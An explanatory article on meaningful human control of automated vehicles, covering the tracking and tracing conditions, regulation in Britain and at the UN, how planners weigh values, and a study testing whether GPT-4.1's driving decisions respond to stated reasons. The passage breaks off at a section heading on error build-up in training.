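# Meaningful human control of autonomous vehicles, in training and after deployment

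## What it means for people to control a vehicle that drives itself

People have meaningful human control of an automated system when its behaviour responds to the reasons of those entitled to direct it, and when someone can trace that behaviour to a person able to answer for it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the phrase into politics in 2013. Philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, later applied it to cars, where the practical question is who is in charge once software does the steering. Candidates include the person in the driver's seat, the engineers who wrote the software, the company that put the vehicle on the road and the authority that approved it.

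### Who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation in a document called J3016. The levels are easiest to understand by asking whether a person or the system watches the road, and which of them responds when the system can no longer handle the driving.

| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot cope |
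|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| 1, driver assistance | The driver, with help in either steering or speed | The driver | The driver |
| 2, partial automation | The system | The driver, at all times | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The system, under set conditions | The system | A person in the vehicle, when the system asks |
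| 4, driverless operation | The system, within set limits | The system | The system, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop |
| 5, full automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system | The system |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) explain in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* that the person in the driver's seat is still driving up to Level 2, but not from Level 3 upwards. At Level 2, the person is still driving even when the car keeps its lane and its distance for an hour without help.

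People and machines divide the driving task between them. In 1985, the psychologist John Michon split this task into strategic planning (where to go and by which route), tactical manoeuvring (overtaking, merging, giving way) and operational control (steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment). SAE calls the tactical and operational parts, including watching the road, the "dynamic driving task", which excludes the choice of destination. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole dynamic driving task.

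No automated driving system on sale or in service can drive everywhere. Each is designed for a set of conditions, called its operational design domain, which includes the kinds of road, weather, speeds and other road users it will meet. A system designed for dry motorways has left its domain when it starts to snow, even if it is still driving well. A vehicle that cannot continue, because it has reached the edge of its domain or because something has broken, should move to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, usually a stop out of traffic, and a Level 4 vehicle must reach it without human help.

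Labels are a poor guide to what a driver must do. SAE keeps the name "driver assistance" for Level 1, but carmakers and regulators often use it for Level 2 as well. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes Level 3 as "supervised autonomy", although nobody at Level 3 has to supervise until the car asks for help. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses as its running example a "conditionally automated" car whose driver must supervise it constantly, which makes it Level 2 by the table above. The two questions are a better way to judge a real vehicle than its label.

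### From weapons to cars

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36, a British campaign group, with putting human control at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons. From 2013 the group circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over each individual attack. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC) made the moral case in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), arguing that a decision to use force belongs with beings who can apply broad principles to a particular situation. In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and about 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

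States liked the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because nobody had defined it. Roff and Moyes, in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, admitted that "meaningful" mainly marked a concept that still had to be defined collectively. Smith (2017), a legal scholar, suspected that people liked the phrase because it was ambiguous. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the same debate, were uneasy about relying on a term with no agreed meaning.

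*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the account of control that most later work on vehicles uses. It draws on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action when the process in them that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of rescue across the street and agrees that he ought to go, but cannot leave the house, fails the condition of responsiveness. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but fails the condition of ownership, because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process by which people act, and apply both conditions to the people and the machine together. They adapt responsiveness into a condition called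 tracking, and ownership into one called tracing.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition when it responds, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery lie between the person and the effect. The test is counterfactual, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a vehicle and a reason to slow down, it has two halves:

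- if the reason were present, the vehicle would slow down;
- if the reason were absent, the vehicle would not slow down on that account.

A good record is not enough to establish either half. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost without error, until researchers found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car might slow outside schools because every school in its training data stood next to a speed hump. It would pass any test on those streets while tracking speed humps rather than schools.

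The vehicle has to track both the facts (a child is standing at the kerb) and the reasons people have in view of those facts (children matter more than punctuality). A change in either should be able to change how the vehicle drives. Learned systems are probabilistic and will never manage this every time, so somebody has to decide how much responsiveness is enough, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no figure.

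They also do not say, in general, whose reasons count. The reasons must be human, but they may belong to a designer or a legislator and override the driver's. For automated driving, they propose that the vehicle must obey all traffic rules set by the public authority, and sometimes unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's own interpretation of them.

This openness has an uncomfortable consequence, which they accept. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because an indiscriminate attack suits the plan, the weapon tracks the commander's reasons and so, on their view, is under meaningful human control. The attack is clearly a crime because someone was in control of it. Control is necessary for acceptable conduct but does not guarantee it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a rival argument that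 only reasons that justify an action count, so a machine obeying its owner's whims is not under meaningful control. The two views are closer on public roads, since on both of them the traffic rules are among the reasons a vehicle must track.

### Tracing

A system meets the tracing condition when at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
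- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The term "tracing" comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver is incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. With automated vehicles, we may trace it to another person as well as to an earlier time. Tracing is also useful before any crash because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress, it requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm.

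Tracing requires the same person to understand the limits of the car and its driver and to know that they are responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe a situation where nobody meets this requirement, in cars that can drive in either manual or automated mode. The manufacturer knows the limits of the software and of human attention, but uses the terms and conditions to shift all responsibility to the driver. The driver knows that she is responsible, but badly overestimates the car or her own ability to take over from it.

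A vehicle can meet the tracking condition without meeting the tracing condition, or the reverse. Imagine a shuttle on a hospital site that gives way to ambulances, waits for patients on crutches and changes its behaviour whenever the hospital changes its rules. Its supplier's engineers understand it but assume that the hospital is responsible for it. The hospital's manager accepts that responsibility but does not know what the shuttle does when a sensor ices over. The shuttle meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition, because nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Now imagine a delivery van whose chief engineer knows that it misreads a police officer's hand signals. She wants it to obey them, but she releases it anyway and takes responsibility for the decision. An investigator could trace everything the van does to her. The van still fails the tracking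 condition, because it drives on when an officer signals it to stop, against her reasons and those behind the law.

Tracing is the easier of the two to score, and Delft researchers have tried to do so. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a 2019 method that rates each person connected with a vehicle on a six-point scale for four things: exercising operational control, being involved at all, understanding the system and understanding their own moral responsibility. The assessor takes the highest score anyone achieves for each of the four, and the lowest of those becomes the vehicle's final score.

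The scoring method can give a vehicle full marks even when no one person scores well on both understanding the system and responsibility. It takes the best score anyone gets on each item, then the lowest of those scores. Suppose a vehicle gets full marks on the first two items, on a scale from 1 to 6. An engineer scores 6 for understanding the system and 2 for responsibility, while a driver scores 2 and 6. The best scores are 6 and 6, so the vehicle gets 6, although tracing is meant to detect exactly this split between maker and driver. Reversing the order fixes the problem. Each person's lower score is taken first, which gives 2 for the engineer and 2 for the driver, and the vehicle then gets the higher of these, which is also 2.

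### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing define what an engineer should achieve but give very little guidance on what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that a system of people and machines should have. The thirteen researchers, including van den Hoven, came from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, and they derived the properties from the two conditions through structured brainstorming. The properties are therefore reasoned proposals, and no experiment has shown that vehicles built this way are under better control.

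An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system can work. A moral operational design domain also specifies the situations in which it is morally permissible for the system to act alone. Everybody knows that a hammer should not be used as a weapon, but the moral limits on a vehicle's use are less obvious, so designers have to set them explicitly. They have to start from reasons such as avoiding crashes, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence, which will sometimes conflict. A driverless taxi might handle the street outside a casualty department well on an average day, but the city and the company may still decide that it should not go there unaided if one badly chosen stop would block an ambulance.

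Once the boundary of the domain is set, geofencing, which confines a vehicle to mapped areas, can help keep the vehicle inside it. So can envelope protection, which aircraft makers use to stop a pilot's commands from taking the plane beyond its limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce this way because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not the software, to decide when to depart from the domain, and to have the option of not using the system at all.

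The people and the software need compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and the division of roles. It is dangerous if the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. Designers also have to decide how much the vehicle should represent about other people, such as whether a pedestrian's position and direction of travel are enough or whether it also needs their age and likely intention.

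**Ability, authority and responsibility in the right order.** A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability to use it:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A driver with the legal right to take over at any time has authority over the car, but lacks the ability to use it if the alarm sounds only at the last second or if years of automated driving have eroded the driver's skill. The driver's responsibility should then shrink accordingly, but in practice drivers tend to keep the responsibility the contract assigned them.

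Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for **explicit links between human decisions and machine actions**. For the forward link, from person to machine, anyone who makes a morally loaded decision about design, deployment or use should know at the time that they are responsible for it. The backward link runs from an outcome to the decisions that led to it, so someone must have logged them. The researchers acknowledge that this is more demanding than the 2018 tracing condition, but think it is necessary because so many people and interacting components contribute to anything a modern vehicle does.

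They hold that a system completely lacking any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four does not guarantee such control. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough is a matter of judgement for each vehicle and place. An assessor can use the list to find faults, but not to certify that a vehicle is under meaningful human control.

### A brake pedal without control, and control without a driver

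In 2016 a Tesla Model S ran into a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and its sensors had failed to recognise the lorry. Tesla argued in its defence that the driver had not been monitoring the car as he was obliged to, despite several warnings to take the wheel.

The brake pedal worked, and the car would have stopped if the driver had pressed it in time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that this would be enough for control of a conventional car but is not enough for this one. The driver had at least two relevant reasons: he wanted to hand over the steering, and he wanted to arrive alive. The car responded to the first but not the second. It could not tell that he was in no state to intervene, so it never slowed down and pulled into the emergency lane, and it then failed to detect the lorry. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such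 reasons on a scale from proximal ones, such as a driver's immediate intentions, to distal ones, such as the general norms of a society. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* says of this kind of failure that "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails", where tracking means responding to the relevant human reasons.

A stop button does not guarantee meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a person "in the loop" may be able to influence only the least important parts of the process, or may know too little to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Even a well-informed person may not have time to react properly. In aviation, where pilots work with automatic collision avoidance, they argue that a pilot should check before the flight whether the system will allow him to do what he may have to do, and that designers should make this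 check feasible. Applied to a car, this means that control is exercised well before an emergency, when someone checks whether the stop button would help.

A human operator's presence neither guarantees control nor is required for it. In the earlier debate over autonomous weapons, one side insisted that a human operator must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that a weapon could remain under control with no operator at the moment of attack, provided that commanders had followed NATO's targeting procedures when they decided to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller can be distant in space and time, but they do not think following the procedures is enough, because a commander can complete every step without understanding the weapon. The operations manager of a driverless fleet is in the same position if they sign the release checklist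 without knowing how the vehicles behave in fog.

A vehicle with an empty driver's seat can be under meaningful human control if it responds to the traffic rules and to the legitimate plans of those who run it, and if someone who understands it is accountable for it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further, arguing that people can drive less and have more control, which they exercise through design, regulation and the road itself. For example, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Typing in a destination does not give a passenger meaningful control. It counts as strategic control in Michon's scheme, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that sense of the word is far too undemanding, because the passenger neither understands nor steers the processes that carry out the plan.

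### Is tracking just another name for good design?

A lift also tracks reasons. It goes to the floor the passenger chose and stays put when overloaded, as its engineers and the safety inspectors intended. An anti-lock brake tracks reasons too, in its way. If tracking means only that a machine does the right thing across a wide range of circumstances, then it describes any well-designed machine, and calling this "human control" reassures people without telling them anything more. A sceptic can add that a vehicle could satisfy the condition without any person taking part in any particular decision it makes, and ask where the human control is.

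Part of the reply is that a car can behave well without meeting the tracking condition. Suppose a city decides that vehicles must leave cyclists two metres of room instead of one and a half. A car with excellent software that nobody can update will go on leaving one and a half. It drives as well as it did the day before, but it has stopped tracking because its behaviour did not change when the people entitled to direct it changed their minds. The condition concerns a relation between people and machine, so nobody can establish that it is met by inspecting the machine alone.

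Tracing adds the requirements that someone understand the vehicle and that someone answer for it. A vehicle that fails either one is not under meaningful human control, however well it performs and whatever its safety record. The lift rightly passes both tests, because engineers understand it and inspectors sign for it. It has no human operator, but Santoni de Sio and colleagues concede that they are offering "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory". They want to preserve responsibility where there is no operator, and a definition that required one would classify every driverless vehicle as out of control.

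The reply works when tracking and tracing are both required, but the objection mostly holds against tracking alone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts that the worry is real for any account that bases responsibility only on tracking. Adding tracing still leaves another difficulty. The relevant reasons for a lift are few and undisputed, whereas those for a car are many and conflicting, and the theory deliberately leaves society to select them. After a crash, a company could pick out the reasons its vehicle happened to follow and declare that the vehicle had tracked them. The test is meaningful only if someone has written down beforehand whose reasons the vehicle must follow and which take priority when they conflict.

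## Deciding which values the vehicle should follow

Specifying whose reasons a vehicle must follow first requires a way to sort those reasons. A single turn of the wheel can have many. For example, a driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to get home to sleep well before work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the vehicle does. The more distant reasons are more abstract, usually come earlier, and affect the vehicle only through the closer ones.

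| Kind of reason | Example behind a slow cyclist | Who usually speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Pull out now; brake now | The driver |
| Plan | Reach the office by nine | The driver or passenger |
| Norm | Stay on this side of a solid line; do not crowd cyclists | Legislators, regulators and the wider public |

These reasons often conflict, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two simple rules as an example of how a vehicle could respond:

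- act on a closer reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one;
- among the reasons that pass this test, act on the closest.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the rules with two stories. Lucy is driving home through fog, straight towards a wreck she cannot see. Her car swerves around it because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to keep going straight. John comes across the same wreck and does not want to stop. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and instructs him to help, because the legal duty to rescue outranks his plan to get home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not advocate cars like John's, and they accept that a different policy could leave more to the driver.

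The two rules settle conflicts between a close reason and a distant one. They don't help when the law against crossing a solid line conflicts with the expectation that drivers will not crowd cyclists, because both are norms and neither is closer than the other.

Real reasons are also harder to assign to people than the table suggests. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, about what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, obeying the rules, efficiency, comfort, fairness and local custom. Designers played a part at every level, from cutting emissions to logging a car that runs a red light. Efficiency could mean choosing a good route or avoiding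 delay at a junction. One specialist pointed out that safety cannot be the only value, because a vehicle that accepted no risk would never move.

### What governments have settled

An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. The commission put human life above animals and property, and held that automated vehicles should be licensed only if they do less harm overall than human drivers. Under its rules, a vehicle in an unavoidable crash may not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition. The commission declined to standardise the choice between one life and another, because it thought such decisions depend too much on the situation. Its rules for dilemmas cover crashes, but not the far more common problem of how long a vehicle should delay its passenger to avoid making a cyclist uneasy.

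In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended handling crash dilemmas through principles for distributing risk among road users. Suryana and colleagues object that this advice assumes a crash is unavoidable and does not fully address routine conflicts of interest. Someone also has to decide what distribution is fair. For example, a vehicle that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic, and a general principle of fairness does not determine how much room it should give.

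Britain is closer to a working standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must prepare a statement of safety principles and use it when judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim at vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at safer roads overall. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper of 17 June, contains a draft of ten principles. A vehicle should

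1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. anticipate and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within its design limits;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

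The government defined "careful and competent" through behaviour of this kind. It considers this standard higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drivers who are tired, distracted or drunk. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it, and several wanted a more ambitious one.

The government considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, needed 56.7 million miles without a human driver to show an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes, and no deployment in Britain is close to that scale. Collision figures would also come too late to help a minister decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road.

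Under the tenth principle, data from human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the traffic rules. A company that teaches its vehicles by copying people therefore cannot treat recordings of whatever motorists do as examples of careful driving.

The draft does not rank the ten principles. When a vehicle is behind a cyclist on a road with a solid line, the first principle favours waiting, but the seventh may favour overtaking. The draft also leaves explainability and the handover of control to a person in the vehicle to other parts of the regulatory framework. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for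 Transport* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of the minister's letter to a parliamentary committee.

The new UN rules use almost the same phrase, requiring an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", in the wording the UK government quotes. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle regulation adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185, the version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, those countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do.

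A manufacturer largely decides for itself what a competent and careful driver would do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises proposed guidance on this standard. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, allowing for national differences. They may compare the vehicle with a model driver, test it against a list of behaviours or combine approaches, and no approach is presumed better than the others.

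Model drivers work well as a standard in some situations. Suryana and colleagues describe earlier UN guidelines that compare an automated vehicle with a skilled driver when, for example, another car cuts in or the car ahead brakes. They call these cases ethically straightforward because everyone benefits if the vehicle avoids the crash. But behind the cyclist, one careful and competent driver might wait while another might pass. Both would meet the standard, so whoever writes the software has to decide what the vehicle does.

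### Rules, rankings and weights

A planner is the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's next movements. It typically generates several possible paths for the next few seconds and selects one. Engineers can build a value into that selection in three main ways.

With a hard rule, the planner discards every path that breaks the rule, however convenient that path would be. An inspector can check this easily. Hard rules cause problems when every available path breaks some rule, or when following a rule defeats its purpose. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle through, which is illegal but arguably serves the common good.

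Ranked rules allow for such conflicts. The planner compares paths on the most important rule and moves to the next only to break a tie. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules are ranked this way, with distant reasons at the top. If the planner measures finely, exact ties are rare, and the lower rules almost never affect the result. Engineers can treat small differences as ties, but then someone has to decide how small a difference must be to count as a tie.

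With weighted costs, the planner gives each path a cost for each value, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

total cost = (weight₁ × cost₁) + (weight₂ × cost₂) + …

The planner then takes the path with the lowest total. Every value now counts, but the planner can trade each one against the others, so it can break a traffic law to avoid a long enough delay. A value that should never be traded away, such as not driving into an oncoming car, therefore belongs in a hard rule that the planner applies before it adds anything up. A team can set the weights by hand or learn them from human corrections, the subject of the next section.

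### Behind a cyclist at a solid line

Delft researchers have based several studies on a video of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, the company's driver-assistance software. The car stays behind a slow cyclist on a road where double solid lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. Waiting is legal, but it delays the passenger and puts pressure on the cyclist, who has a car close behind.

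The numbers below are purely illustrative. Each cost runs from 0 (no objection) to 1 (the worst case).

| | Legality | Pressure on the cyclist | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cost of passing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weights, set A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weights, set B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

With set A, the totals are:

- waiting: (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.34
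- passing: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.33

The vehicle passes. With set B, they are:

- waiting: (0.6 × 0) + (0.25 × 0.6) + (0.15 × 0.8) = 0.27
- passing: (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.15 × 0.1) = 0.365

The vehicle waits.

The vehicle breaks the law under set A, even though both sets give legality the largest weight and a reader would probably call either one law-abiding. If the other two weights keep their ratio of three to two, the decision changes when the weight on legality reaches about 0.51. The cost estimates matter just as much. Under set A, reducing the cost of delay from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the total for waiting to 0.32, and the vehicle waits. An engineer who adjusts how the software measures delay can therefore change whether the vehicle obeys the law, perhaps without noticing.

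A hard rule against crossing the line would make the vehicle wait, whatever the other numbers were. A ranking with legality at the top would also make it wait, but a ranking that put the cyclist first would make it pass.

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists, mostly about what the vehicle would do, but seven also gave a view on what it should do. Six of them wanted it to overtake, arguing that following for a long time frustrates people, makes the cyclist uncomfortable and can itself create risk. The seventh, who was the only lawyer, wanted it to wait.

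Another specialist said that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph in this situation. With that exception, passing breaks no law, and it also scores better than waiting on the other two criteria, so it is the better choice whatever the weights. The legislature can remove the dilemma by writing the exception into the traffic rules, where everyone can see it. This seems much better than letting each company hide its own exception in its choice of weights.

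### Scoring paths by people's reasons

The worked example has a cost for each value but does not show whose value it is. Suryana and colleagues attach each reason to a person. Their simulated vehicle meets a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the vehicle to keep to its lane, a driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. Each path gets a score, where higher is better:

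score = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Each F is one person's average satisfaction over the whole path, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each w is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The driver's satisfaction starts to fall after a certain time behind the cyclist. The cyclist's satisfaction falls if the vehicle comes too close or follows for too long.

B is a balance factor, which is meant to stop a company from ignoring anybody. It equals 1 when all three people have equal weight, and 0 when one of them has none. In between, it is the product of two numbers:

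- the smallest ratio of a person's weight to their ideal weight, which is normally an equal share;
- 1 minus a measure of how far all the weights depart from the ideal.

The published formula gives 0.404 for weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the paper reports 0.487. Anyone who implements the method should check the calculation.

A bigger problem with B is that it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same amount and cannot change which path ranks first. If a company gave the cyclist a weight of 0.01, the vehicle would choose the same path it would have chosen without B. A regulator could still use a low B as a warning sign that the weights are lopsided.

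Suryana and colleagues compared four paths: overtaking a cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This result is uncomfortable because they describe the small-gap path as showing "limited concern" for the cyclist and the policymaker.

The formulas help to explain it. A vehicle one metre inside the cyclist's safety distance still scores 0.82 out of 1 for safety at that moment, and a close pass is brief, so it has little effect on the average. A vehicle one metre over the centre line also scores 0.82 with the policymaker, though Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might see crossing the line as simply illegal. Weighting everyone equally does not make the outcome fair if the formulas understate what one of them could lose.

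Small changes in the weights could switch the vehicle abruptly from one path to another, as in the worked example. The method lets an assessor see these switches by checking which path a given set of weights produces. The assessor can also work backwards from the path a vehicle took to the weights that would explain it. Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could do this when approving a vehicle, without seeing the company's source code. So far they have demonstrated the method only in a simulation with one vehicle and one cyclist.

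### Testing whether a model responds to reasons

Some vehicles have no list of weights to inspect. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for everything from perception to decision. GlobalAutoRegs lists an October 2026 proposal from Japan for UN regulators to examine such systems because it is hard to see how they reach decisions. Other developers are experimenting with vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. These models can give a fluent explanation for a decision, but the explanation may be unrelated to how the decision was made.

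In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving such a model human reasons changes its decisions. They showed three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a picture of the cyclist scene with an empty opposite lane, and told the models that the vehicle had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds. Some prompts only gave the model its role as the vehicle's decision-maker. Others added the 13 kinds of reason from the interviews, with avoiding physical harm always first. Some also told the model to reason step by step, or to compare the two options as separate branches. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times and counted how often the model chose to overtake.

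| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, any style of reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons only | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, comparing branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Despite the jump from 0 to 30, the researchers say they have not shown that the reasons caused the decisions. They always added all 13 reasons together, so nobody can tell which ones mattered, or whether any long passage about trade-offs would have had the same effect. They also selected the prompt for the next stage partly because its answers matched the specialists' preference for overtaking.

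In the second stage, they used GPT-4.1 with the branching prompt and added an oncoming vehicle. They varied how many seconds away it was, whether another car was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the vehicle had been following the cyclist, and whether GPT-4.1's explanation was limited to a few sentences. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times, then fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor. The baseline was the case with the oncoming vehicle at its closest, the shortest following time, no car behind, no hurry and no limit on the explanation.

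| Change from the starting point | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
| Car behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Following for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 11.9% (no significant effect) |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model does badly on the counterfactual test for tracking, although it responds to the gap as anyone would want. Following time stood for the cyclist's discomfort and the driver's impatience, which were among the main reasons for overtaking, but it made no detectable difference. A passenger in a hurry made the model less likely to overtake. The length allowed for the explanation had the largest effect, changing the odds by a factor of about 66, compared with 20 for the gap, even though it gives nobody a reason to want the vehicle to overtake.

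In an earlier check with no limit on the length of its explanation, the model overtook more often when a vehicle was coming, 8.5 seconds away (93% of runs), than when the road was empty (77%). Suryana and colleagues count the 93% as agreement with the specialists, but the specialists had been looking at an empty lane. The answers with an oncoming vehicle also took almost 20 seconds on average to generate, by which time that vehicle would have gone past. With short explanations, answers took four to six seconds, and the model almost always overtook on the empty road and never did so when a vehicle was coming. The researchers used short explanations when they connected the model to a driving simulator, where it behaved sensibly in both scenes.

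GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a newer one might respond quite differently. The procedure is more useful than the results because it works on any model and needs no access to its internals. A stricter version would remove the reasons one at a time, reverse their priority, and add irrelevant text of the same length to see whether that also changes the decision.

### Who may set the weights

Suryana and colleagues do not say what the weights should be or who should choose them. The ordering of reasons suggests dividing authority so that the people who speak for each kind of reason decide about that kind.

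Legislators and regulators should decide whether a vehicle may ever break a traffic rule. An engineer who picks set A decides that every vehicle in the fleet will cross a solid line whenever the calculation favors crossing, whereas a motorist who crosses one makes a single decision on one road. If the authorities want exceptions, they should state the conditions, as the British rule on slow cyclists does.

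Within the law, the company has to choose how to measure comfort, delay and pressure, and how to weight them against each other, because nobody else knows the software well enough. It should name the person who approved those choices. That person also needs to understand how the weights affect the vehicle's driving, or the approval will not satisfy the tracing condition.

Passengers can reasonably choose a route or a gentler ride, but they should not be able to sacrifice other people's safety or comfort. Suppose the vehicle uses set B and has a "hurry" button that moves 0.1 of the weight from legality to delay. Pressing it makes the penalty 0.35 for waiting and 0.325 for passing, so the vehicle crosses the line.

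Cyclists cannot control the vehicle and have no contract with the company, so regulators have to represent cyclists' interests. Regulators can check the vehicle against the draft British principle that no group should face a disproportionate increase in risk.

All of this can go into a short written record for each situation that the designers expect to be difficult. For the cyclist, it might state that

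- the vehicle crosses a solid line only where the law allows it, on the authority of the legislature;
- it passes only if the opposite lane is clear for the whole manoeuvre, with a minimum gap that the regulator has accepted;
- among the paths that remain, pressure on the cyclist counts for more than delay, by a ratio that a named safety manager approved on a given date.

An assessor can then test the vehicle against the record by changing one thing at a time in simulation. For example, if crossing the line becomes lawful and the lane is clear, the vehicle should pass. If it still waits, something other than the written values is determining its behavior.

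## Training a driving policy with human corrections

A team can have people show a vehicle how to drive instead of setting its weights by hand. The simplest way, called behavioural cloning, is to record careful drivers and train a driving policy, the mapping from what the vehicle senses to what it does, to copy them. Careful drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of steering away from it. Once the vehicle drifts slightly, it is in a situation the recordings do not cover, so the policy steers badly and the vehicle drifts further. Human corrections during training fill this gap, because people respond to the situations the policy leads to. A supervisor can also object to a manoeuvre without being able to say which rule it broke.

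### How errors build up

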